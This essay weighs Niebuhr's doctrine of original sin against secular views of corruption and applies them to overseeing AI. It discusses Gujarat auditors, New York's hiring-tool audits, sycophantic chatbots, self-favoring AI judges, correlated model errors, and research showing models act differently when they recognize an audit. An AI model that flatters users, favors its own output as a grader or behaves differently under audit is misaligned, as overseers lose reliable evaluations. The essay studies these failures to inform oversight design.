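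Suppose a laboratory and a small charity distort the evidence equally, each in its own favor. The laboratory understates the risk of a model that 100 million people use, and the charity overstates it in a newsletter with 10,000 readers. A regulator who looked only for bias would find the two equal and might dismiss both. Niebuhr's distinction gives her a reason to deal with the laboratory first, because guilt in this sense increases with power. The charity could become much guiltier if its exaggeration persuaded a government to withdraw a program that was catching cancers early.

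When Niebuhr calls people "equally sinners," he means that nobody is righteous before God, so the regulator can still find one party more honest than the other. The phrase can't sensibly mean that everyone is biased to the same degree, since nobody has measured that and it is probably false.

### Secular counterparts

Secular thinkers defended parts of the universality claim long before Niebuhr. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a government "every man must be supposed a knave", though he said it seems strange that a maxim should be true in politics when it is "false in fact". He therefore adopted the scope thesis as a working assumption without believing it. He explained that people are more honest in private than in public life, and will go further for their party than for themselves because their own side will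 approve of whatever they do for it. Niebuhr also thought groups more selfish than individuals, but he would not have exempted individuals from corruption.

James Madison, a principal drafter of the United States Constitution, is closer to Niebuhr. His remark in *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788) that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary" applies to rulers as well as subjects. In No. 10 he argues that people's opinions and passions will influence each other as long as reason is linked to self-love, which is a version of the extent thesis. He also concludes that nobody can remove the causes of faction, so government has to control its effects. This is the incapacity thesis without any mention of grace. But in No. 55 he says that human nature also has qualities that deserve esteem and confidence.

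Immanuel Kant came closest of all to the Reformed doctrine. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he argued that all human beings have a propensity to put self-love ahead of the moral law, which he called radical evil. He thought that people deceive themselves about their motives and can never be sure of their deepest ones. He also held them responsible for the propensity, because he thought each person freely brings it about. He differed from the Reformed doctrine on the extent of corruption, because he thought that reason never loses its grasp of the moral law, even in the worst people. He also differed on incapacity, arguing that although human powers can't root out the evil, people ought to become better and so must be able to, perhaps with help from God that they have first made themselves worthy to receive.

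Public choice theory applies economists' model of self-interested behavior to government. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out an early version in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The theory's central idea is that people don't become more public-spirited when they take public office, so anyone who assumes that firms are self-interested should assume the same of regulators. This extends the scope thesis to overseers. But public choice theorists usually assume that officials are competent judges of their own interests, and don't regard self-interest as a disease or a cause for blame. The theory explains little about an auditor whose salary, career and friendships don't depend on her verdict.

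Fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs could be mistaken, applies to her, and a fallibilist would tell her to keep checking her test. But unlike Niebuhr and Madison, fallibilism gives no reason to expect her mistakes to favor her own work.

The computer engineer Wei Dai similarly argued in *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018) that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, so designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and human values formed in ordinary life might also fail when people gain enormous power or meet arguments designed to manipulate them. His concern is broader than fallibilism because it covers people's values as well as their knowledge, but he describes a design defect and blames no one for it. He also hoped that AI could help, for example by supporting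 moral and philosophical reflection. Someone who thinks machines inherit their makers' sin would expect less from that help.

| | Scope | Extent | Concealment | Incapacity | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Assumed for design, false in fact | No | No | No | No |
| Madison | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, but government can control the effects | No |
| Kant | Yes | No, reason keeps the moral law | Yes | Partly | Yes |
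| Public choice theory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fallibilism | Yes | Beliefs only | Partly | No, inquiry corrects errors | No |
| Wei Dai | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, AI might help | No |

### The charge that the theology is idle

If secular thinkers already had much of this, Niebuhr's theology may have added nothing to his politics. Two American philosophers made that charge in the magazine *Partisan Review*. In *The New Failure of Nerve*, Sidney Hook (1943) admired Niebuhr's judgment but argued that none of his political positions depended on his theology. A reader could accept the theology and reject the politics, or accept the politics, as many of Niebuhr's friends did, and treat the theology as moving rhetoric.

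Hook misread Niebuhr when he reduced original sin to the discovery that human beings are limited. Niebuhr said repeatedly that finitude is not sin. Hook made a better objection when he wrote that Niebuhr can warn that no claim is completely justified but can't tell anyone how far a particular claim is justified, which is what people need to know. Likewise, knowing that its auditor is a sinner doesn't tell the agency whether to trust her report. Hook preferred scientific method, in which people check one another's claims and trace the interests behind them. He also doubted that an appeal to God could settle a conflict between partial views, since those who make the appeal have only their own limited idea of God.

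White compared Niebuhr with John Dewey, the secular philosopher whom Niebuhr's admirers thought naive about human nature. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Niebuhr and his secular opponents agree that people are imperfect.
2. Political decisions depend on how imperfect people are, and in what ways.
3. The doctrine of original sin does not settle this.
4. Niebuhr's answer changed because he watched Stalin, Hitler, Mussolini and Franco.
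5. Secular thinkers can learn from the same events.
6. So Niebuhr's political conclusions do not need the doctrine.

On the first premise, White argues that Dewey was not a child of light if the term means someone who believes that restraining self-interest is easy or that people will one day restrain it completely, because Dewey believed neither. White concedes that Dewey's later writings sometimes made a better society sound easy to reach. In support of the third premise, White observes that Niebuhr held the same doctrine of human nature when he defended socialism as when he later criticized central planning. White says that people may all stand somewhere between the serpent and the dove, but that the serious question is "How close?"

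The argument is weakest at the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because a belief can be compatible with many policies and still count against some of them. James Nuechterlein recalls in First Things' *Sin, Theodicy & Politics* that he read White's critique before reading Niebuhr and sided with Niebuhr anyway. In a passage that Joseph Hartman (2015) quotes, Nuechterlein allows that Niebuhr's theology fits several political positions but says that it pushes each of them in a conservative direction. If he is right, the doctrine has some political effect. However, Madison's view of human nature would push in much the same direction, so this reply answers the objection to the universality claim without showing that the claim has to be theological.

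White also objected to Niebuhr's use of evidence. Niebuhr appealed to history in support of original sin and, according to America, liked to quip that it is the only empirically verifiable Christian doctrine. But White argued that Niebuhr's conviction rested on faith, so he would have kept it even if history had gone against him. White thought this was a particular problem for the "atheists for Niebuhr", who praised his view of human nature but did not share his faith. They would need evidence, and White thought Niebuhr's examples fell well short of showing that selfishness is inescapable. That seems right, although other people can still test a claim that one person holds on faith.

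### The reply

Niebuhr's defenders answer that his secular admirers misunderstood him. *The Politics of Original Sin*, a study of how Cold War thinkers used Niebuhr's work, examines the political realists Hans Morgenthau, George Kennan and Arthur Schlesinger. All three assumed they could adopt his political insights without his theology. According to the study, they absorbed more of the theology than they intended and misconstrued some of his most profound insights.

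In Hartman's account, Niebuhr wanted people to pursue their political aims vigorously while admitting that those aims were partial and tainted, and to forgive their opponents. He thought such humility came only from a religion that confronts people with someone greater and purer than themselves. A realist who drops the religion could easily treat original sin as a theory about other people, and design checks on his rivals without asking who should check him.

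This is a good reply to anyone who claims to follow Niebuhr, but it doesn't answer Hook or White. They could agree that Niebuhr reached his conclusions through theology and still say that others can reach them without it. Madison's maxim about angels applied to those who govern, and Kant wrote about everyone's self-deception, including his own. Even some theologians find Niebuhr's claim for Christianity too strong. He wrote that people know themselves truly only when God confronts them, and Ogden objects in *Niebuhr on Revelation* that the argument turns into a "self-serving apologetic". If corruption is universal, as Niebuhr held, we should expect a theologian's theory to be somewhat self-serving too.

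In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), Niebuhr called his earlier description of universal self-regard as original sin a pedagogical error, because the term repelled the modern readers he wanted to persuade. He still thought the term was correct. But if he could have made the same point to those readers in other words, the part of the doctrine they needed was not distinctively theological.

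### Which theses have no secular equivalent

The theses about scope, extent and concealment have secular equivalents, which an atheist could assemble from Madison and Kant. These are the theses that bear on whether to trust an auditor's report. The incapacity thesis also has an equivalent if it means that people can't rid themselves of self-interest and should guard against its effects. The stronger claim that only God's grace can heal the fault, and that no help from other people or machines would ever be enough, has no secular equivalent. Kant left room for divine help but still insisted that people must be able to do their own part.

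Christian and secular accounts also differ on guilt. Kant blamed everyone for a corrupt propensity, and some secular philosophers think blame is compatible with inevitability, but none of them holds that a person answers to God for it. If the odd answers turn out to be a false alarm, the auditor was right to pass the model, even though she ignored her colleague out of vanity. The agency has a correct report and may never learn that anything went wrong. Kant would say that she broke a law her own reason gives her. A Christian would add that she wronged God and needs God's forgiveness.

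## Does universal corruption predict anything about overseers?

Christians often reply to the complaint that original sin is a matter of faith by saying it is the one doctrine anybody can confirm by looking around. If that's right, the conduct of overseers should be evidence for the doctrine. An overseer here is anyone or anything that checks an AI system or its maker, such as a rater, an auditor, a regulator or another AI model.

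### The "empirically verifiable" doctrine

Reinhold Niebuhr was quoting the Times Literary Supplement when he wrote that original sin is "the only empirically verifiable doctrine of the Christian faith", though the line is usually credited to him. He named the source in *Man's Nature and His Communities*, the late book in which he regretted using the term "original sin", and said he still thought the paper substantially correct. Richardson (2014), in *Unoriginal sin*, a Christian Century editorial, reports that Niebuhr "once wrote" the line, and the National Association of Scholars' *Democracy and Sin* calls it his famous observation. G. K. Chesterton had made nearly the same remark in *Orthodoxy* in 1908. In the passage reprinted in Goroncy's *Chesterton on original sin*, he calls the doctrine the only part of Christian theology "which can really be proved" and teases some followers of the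 preacher R. J. Campbell for denying human sin, "which they can see in the street."

Anyone, including an atheist, can see the wrongdoing in Richardson's list of Niebuhr's evidence, such as violence, mistreatment of the vulnerable and greed in economic systems, but nobody can see a broken relation to God. Morton White's essay in Partisan Review explains that in Niebuhr's theory this unseen part is unbelief, the "extra factor" behind all the other sins. An observer could confirm that people are finite, free, anxious and badly behaved without learning whether unbelief contributed to their behavior. Comparing them with people who have escaped unbelief won't help either, because on White's reading of Niebuhr even contrition gives no permanent protection.

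A defender can answer that scientists often confirm causes they can't see. Nobody has seen an electron, but physicists who assume electrons exist make correct predictions. That is a good answer if the doctrine also makes predictions. Niebuhr wrote that every page of human history attests to original sin, but this is a claim about how much evidence there is, not what that evidence rules out. White preferred John Dewey's approach, which he described in Partisan Review as using empirical methods to find out what people are likely to achieve.

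### What a vague prediction earns

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers measure how often auditors in some industry misreport what they find, and sort the possible results into ten bands, from 0–10% of audits to 90–100%. Someone who says only that auditors are sinful has no reason to prefer any band, and so gives each a probability of 0.1. A rival who thinks the auditors are well paid and well watched puts 0.8 on the lowest band and about 0.022 on each of the other nine. A preacher who makes the bolder claim that most audits are false puts 0.18 on each of the top five bands and 0.02 on each of the bottom five.

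| Observed rate of misconduct | Vague claim | Bold claim | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 60–70% | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.022 |

If the rate is 6%, the evidence favors the rival over the vague claim by eight to one. Someone who started with even odds should now give the vague claim one chance in nine. A preacher could cite every case of misconduct as proof of sin, but the rival still predicted the rate much better.

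If the rate turns out to be 65%, the vague claim beats the rival by 4.5 to one, so even a vague claim can gain support when the rival is confident and wrong. The bold claim beats the rival by about eight to one, but only by taking the risk of losing by 40 to one if the rate had been low. The prediction that some auditor somewhere will misbehave is the safest and least informative, because every account implies it. Stephen Driscoll's "test" of total depravity on early chatbots had a similar weakness, since people who had never heard of the doctrine expected the same result.

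The claim that corruption is universal suggests three sharper predictions about oversight. They don't strictly follow from the claim, but someone who believes it should find them more natural than most people would.

| Prediction | Incentives alone | Finitude alone | Universal corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct remains after reformers repair the incentives | Only where the new rewards have gaps | Honest mistakes remain | Yes, and it favors the overseer |
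| Overseers miss faults in themselves that they notice in others | Only where noticing would cost them something | Perhaps, if people know themselves differently from others | Yes |
| Overseers share one another's faults | If the same people reward them | If they find the same things hard | Yes, though this needs an argument |

### Repaired incentives: the auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the first prediction comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently took no pollution readings.

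*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. The researchers changed four things for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

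Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants still under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found 59% over it. A narrow band just below the limit contained 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

The table shows how far, in percentage points, the auditors' reports exceeded the engineers' findings across all pollutants. The figures for the reformed system come from subtracting the measured effect of the reform.

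| Excess in the auditors' reports | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Readings within the limit, water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Readings within the limit, air | 31.1 | −3.4 |
| Readings just below the limit, all pollutants | 27.0 | 8.5 |

Finitude alone explains very little of this. Honest measurement errors should fall on both sides of a limit, but these readings clustered just below it. Changing who pays auditors also doesn't make them more knowledgeable. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed one.

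The incentive account predicted the result well. False reports of compliance fell by 81%, and the plants also cut their pollution, apparently because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues had suggested that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues saw their experiment as a test of whether changing auditors' rewards could overcome such ties, and it mostly did.

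Some false reporting continued after the reform, as Duflo and colleagues note and as a believer in universal corruption would have predicted. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the 5.4 points overall, but not the 10.7 points on water or the cluster just below the limit.

But the repair was incomplete. Plants could still try to bribe auditors, and the bonus formula let errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a water reading that was too low could offset an air reading that was too high. The remaining excess of readings within the limit was confined to water, though air readings also still bunched just below the limit. Nobody has shown that the auditors exploited the formula, but the incentive account predicts trouble there, so adding sin to that account barely changes how probable these remaining problems are. A theologian who had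 predicted that changing the rewards would merely move the lying elsewhere would have been mostly wrong.

### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried something similar with AI, though it left much more of the old incentives in place. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool was audited for bias within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

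The audits compare groups by their impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software counts. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that threshold, and several had clients who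 paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Financial incentives explain most of this. A bad ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Employers who withhold bad results are therefore doing what the incentive account predicts. Nobody has repaired those incentives, so the employers' silence isn't evidence of what would happen if somebody did.

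*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, and 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Still, many auditors reported findings that their clients can't have welcomed.

Other audits were of very little use. A few relied on made-up applicants, in one case with scores from a random number generator. One auditor regularly declared that tools had "passed", even when race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case of it declaring a failure. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Where auditors disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged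 to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that audit rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and that different ways of building the test data can give very different results. An auditor could therefore favor a client through a series of choices that each look reasonable. Another auditor could make the same choices because the client had no better data, and the published reports don't let a reader tell which happened.

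### A regulator with nothing to sell

The DCWP officials who review these audits are a cleaner test, since they earn no fees by being lenient. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's team reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. The team also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP.

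Fees can't explain that, but ignorance might. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for will miss problems, and a missed problem always looks like a pass. The errors will then all favor the employers, even if the reviewer doesn't want to favor anyone. In Gujarat, by contrast, an incompetent auditor could have got a reading too high or too low.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain the failure, because help was available. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it did neither. A theologian might call this sloth, while a manager might say that a small team had other things to do. An economist would add that an official who finds 17 problems then has to deal with all of them. Changing one of these possible causes would help tell the explanations apart. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,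 and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff. If trained reviewers with enough time still pass bad audits, sloth will be a more likely explanation than it is now.

The same episode counts against any strong version of the universality claim, because the Comptroller's auditors caught the problems even though, on the Christian view, they are sinners too.

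### Blindness to one's own faults

The doctrine's second prediction has the best support. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described common biases to people and asked how much each one affected them and others. People rated themselves less biased than the average American, their classmates and fellow travelers at an airport. In another experiment, students took a test, learned that they had done well or badly, and then judged how good the test was. Those who had done well tended to rate the test highly. Students saw bias when a fellow student judged the test this way, but not in their own judgment.

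The government auditor in the previous section was in much the same position, since she had to decide whether odd answers discredited her own test. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, whose job is to judge evidence such as fingerprints impartially. About seven in ten thought bias was a concern in forensic science as a whole, but only about a quarter thought it affected their own judgments.

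Intelligence doesn't do much to reduce the bias blind spot either. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. The Reformed view that sin damages reason itself fits this result better than the view that the blind spot comes from a lack of intelligence.

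The incentive account, at least in its financial form, explains little here, because nobody paid the students to think themselves fair. Christians also described the pattern long before psychologists did. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus asks why people notice the speck in a neighbor's eye and miss the plank in their own. Because this idea was already central to the Christian view of human beings, that view deserves some credit when surveys support it, and more than a theory fitted to the surveys afterwards.

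However, finitude can explain more of the blind spot than one might expect. People judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward, where most bias leaves no trace. An auditor who searches her thoughts for a wish to protect her test, and finds none, will honestly conclude that she is unbiased. She can't search her colleague's thoughts, so she judges him by his conduct. On this explanation, even a sinless person with a human mind would be prone to the error. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, tested the idea by having some people first read about how much judgment happens outside awareness. Those readers no longer claimed to be less biased than others.

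If the cause were pride, one short article should not cure it. The result comes from a questionnaire, though, and someone can admit to being as biased as everybody else and then defend her own test as stubbornly as before. Pronin and her colleagues also thought that wanting to think well of oneself played some part, alongside the limits of introspection. A mixed explanation seems likely, and it could include something that Christians would recognize as pride and that ordinary psychology can also explain.

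### Raters who like to be agreed with

Companies train chatbots partly by having raters choose the better of two answers, then training the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed one set of these comparisons and found that whether an answer matched the user's own beliefs was among the best predictors of whether raters would prefer it.

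They also tested a preference model, a program trained to score answers as human raters would, on answers to people who held various misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time.

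In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the results of its formal tests and a trial with users looked good.

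Either vanity or ignorance could explain why raters prefer answers they agree with, though vanity is the more obvious explanation. Incentives explain this less well, because raters gain nothing by choosing those answers. A rater who sincerely believes that people use only a tenth of their brains will mark the answer that agrees with her as correct, even if she has no vanity. To separate vanity from ignorance, researchers could give raters the right answers in advance and see whether they still preferred answers that agreed with them. The GPT-4o case also has an ordinary explanation, which is that measurements favored the release and only a vague unease counted against it. Human overseers there noticed the fault in time but failed to persuade those who decided on the release.

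### Judges that like their own work

AI models now do much of the grading of other models' output, and they tend to favor their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had models score news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people, and found that they gave their own summaries higher scores than human judges thought they deserved. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, the favoritism grew or shrank with that ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found the same problem in six recent models, which preferred their own output to better work by people on tasks from Epoch's own research.

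In a person this would look like pride. But Jesse Couenhoven observed that only persons can sin, and few people would call a grading program a sinner. Someone could still suggest, following Xu or McKenzie, that the model has copied human vanity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offer a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A language model gives higher scores than people do to text it can easily predict, whether or not it wrote that text, and it can usually predict its own text very easily.

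Finitude can therefore produce an error that always favors the self, because an overseer can systematically prefer its own work without any self-regard, just because its own way of doing things seems natural to it. A human overseer such as the government auditor may likewise find her own test convincing partly because she understands it well, so her preference for it is weaker evidence of pride than it looks.

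### Errors in common

The third prediction is correlated failure, meaning that several overseers tend to miss the same fault because they share its cause. For AI models the evidence is strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

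*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A company that replaces its own grader with a rival's may therefore remove less favoritism than it hopes.

None of this needs a moral cause. The models learned from much the same text by much the same methods, which is enough to make them share errors. People working separately also make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance.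 Some parts of the problem were just harder than others, and the students had no common interest in getting those cases wrong.

Universal corruption may not lead to shared errors. If three auditors are each too fond of their own test, they will make different errors and disagree. Two rival laboratories auditing each other would be biased in opposite ways, and an observer might learn a lot from hearing both. James Madison hoped for a similar effect from setting one officeholder's ambition against another's. Selfishness makes people fail together only when their interests coincide, as when every auditor in a market depends on the same few clients. That was roughly the situation in Gujarat, and the incentive account describes it adequately.

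The evidence for shared errors is good, but it points to finitude and common training much more than to sin. A theologian could look for more specific shared errors, such as every auditor in a profession overrating what audits can achieve. Auditors would all have a motive to believe that, even if they competed fiercely.

### Overseers who do well

A believer in universal corruption also has to explain why some overseers do their jobs. The New York evidence includes several who did, among them the auditors who reported low ratios to paying clients. Even under Gujarat's old system, where the plant paid for the report and could hire a different auditor, about 17% of the readings auditors submitted were above the legal limit.

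These cases are also slightly hard to explain by incentives, though incentives may still account for them. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so reporting a small excess may have done the client little harm. In New York, a client could accept an unwelcome audit and keep it off the website.

Reformed theologians reply that total depravity never meant that people are as bad as they could be. Many also teach "common grace", the idea that God restrains evil and makes real goodness possible in believers and unbelievers alike, so an honest auditor is no surprise. But if sin explains the auditors who lie and common grace explains the ones who don't, the two doctrines together fit any rate of misconduct, and the prediction is again 0.1 in every band.

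To get out of that position, a theologian would have to say where good overseers are likely to be found. Christianity has long recommended regular examination of conscience, in which people review their own conduct for faults they would rather not find. The theologian could predict that auditors who keep up some such practice will withdraw their own mistaken findings more often than colleagues with the same pay, training and workload. Researchers could check that against the record of corrections. If the prediction held, a psychologist would say that practice in self-criticism makes people better at it, and the theologian would need a further prediction to show that God played any part.

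## What the claim would change in the design of oversight

Some overseers are honest, but anyone who designs a system of oversight doesn't know which ones. The universality claim seems to make designing such a system hopeless. If the developer of an AI system is corrupt, someone should check it, but the auditor is corrupt too, and so is the official who reviews the auditor. Adding more overseers never produces one whom everybody can safely trust.

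Taken at face value, this regress would be a reason not to bother with overseers at all. Some simple arithmetic shows why it isn't.

### When another checker helps

Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each person who checks it has a 20% chance of missing the fault. If their misses are independent, two checkers both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. The three together do well, even though none of them is especially reliable and nobody checks the last one. A fourth would reduce the chance that all of them miss it only to 0.16%, so at some point another checker isn't worth adding and the chain can stop.

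Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a common cause, which fools all of them together 10% of the time. Each still misses 20% overall, so each must miss about 11.1% of the remaining cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The chance that all three miss the fault is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%.

| Number of checkers | All miss the fault, if misses are independent | All miss the fault, if half of each one's misses are shared |
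|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Each checker in the last column is, individually, as good as the others. Ten much worse checkers, each independently missing half of all faults, would all miss a given fault only about 0.1% of the time. So a designer who learns that all her overseers are corrupt still most needs to know whether they are corrupt in the same way.

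This also affects how far a clean report can be trusted. Suppose 10% of models have the fault and sound models always pass. After one checker passes a model, the chance that it has the fault is about 2.2%. After three passes, the chance is below 0.1% if the checkers are independent, but 1.1% with the shared cause. A company could truthfully advertise three clean audits in either case.

Adding checkers can also block more sound models. If three checkers each wrongly object to 10% of sound models, independently of one another, and one objection is enough to stop a release, they will stop about 27% of sound models. Three checkers who divide the work are no safer than one, because only one of them checks for each fault.

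Several auditors can fail together because of a shared moral fault, such as greed for the same client's fees, but the cause may also lie in the model. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes August 2026 research by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which found that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A model that can recognize an audit could fool three sincere auditors as easily as one.

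### Setting rivals to check one another

In *The Federalist* No. 51, James Madison answered the regress by having officeholders check each other, so that none is left without oversight. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Each branch wants to keep its own powers, so it will resist when the others overreach. Its officeholders need both a personal motive to resist and the legal means to do so. An auditor who wants to expose a laboratory but can't see its records lacks the means.

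The scheme assumes that the rivals' faults conflict. Suppose the true chance that a model would help someone carry out a serious attack is 10%. The developer's own testers say 5%, and a competitor's testers say 20%. A regulator who hears both knows they disagree, and each side has a reason to show her the flaws in the other's evidence. But if both companies mainly want regulators to leave the industry alone, both may say 5%, and their agreement will look to her like confirmation.

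In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed something close to Madison's scheme. He suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, though some people thought the fierce competition between them made this unlikely (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). That competition would also give the reviewers a motive to look hard for faults. They would probably be good at finding a fault peculiar to one laboratory, but worse at finding one that every laboratory would rather ignore. Two laboratories that expected to review each other again might also agree to be lenient.

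Reinhold Niebuhr also wanted rival interests to restrain one another, but he did not think a balance of power was enough. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man* he warned that a balance of power with no government over it is always close to anarchy, while a government strong enough to keep order can become tyrannical. He admired democracies for making resistance to government part of government itself.

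Niebuhr's best-known argument for this, in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, is that the human capacity for justice makes democracy possible and the human inclination to injustice makes it necessary. Both halves matter for the regress. If people had no capacity for justice, rivals would either fight or collude, and nobody would accept a ruling that went against them. Citizens could pick a wise ruler and leave him unchecked if people had no inclination to injustice. Niebuhr thought that complete pessimism about people leads to support for absolute rulers, as it did for Thomas Hobbes, because only overwhelming force then seems able to keep order. But Hobbes's pessimism about people applies to the ruler too.

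In AI oversight, Hobbes's solution would be a single agency, or a single very capable AI model, whose verdicts nobody could challenge. Niebuhr's argument counts against that no matter how good the agency's first director is, because unchecked power makes the inclination to injustice worse.

### What each account recommends

The secular explanations and the universality claim lead to different advice about an outside auditor, but a government could follow all of it.

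| Explanation of AI failure | Main remedy | What it asks of an outside auditor | Can a good enough auditor have the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | Better data | To test the system on cases the company did not choose | Yes |
| Faulty objectives | Better objectives, revised as people learn | To measure the harm itself instead of a convenient stand-in | Only until her measure stops working |
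| Bad incentives | Better incentives | To gain nothing from a favorable verdict | Yes, while that remains true |
| Universal corruption | Divided power with no final trusted overseer | To accept checks by people with different interests | No |

The last row is the most distinctive of the four, but David Hume's maxim that constitutions should treat everyone as a knave leads to nearly the same design. The two approaches differ when an auditor has nothing to gain. Someone applying Hume's maxim strictly could stop checking her, but a believer in universal corruption would keep checking, as would a psychologist who knows about the bias blind spot.

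A secular writer can also conclude that oversight never ends. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that AI safety is a continuing task that no test of a model can complete. Part of the argument is mathematical. No procedure can decide in every case whether a sufficiently general system will behave as required, though narrower systems may be easier to verify. Another part concerns whose values a model should follow. Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, and Großmann replies that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. This is also a regress, and it doesn't depend on anyone being wicked.

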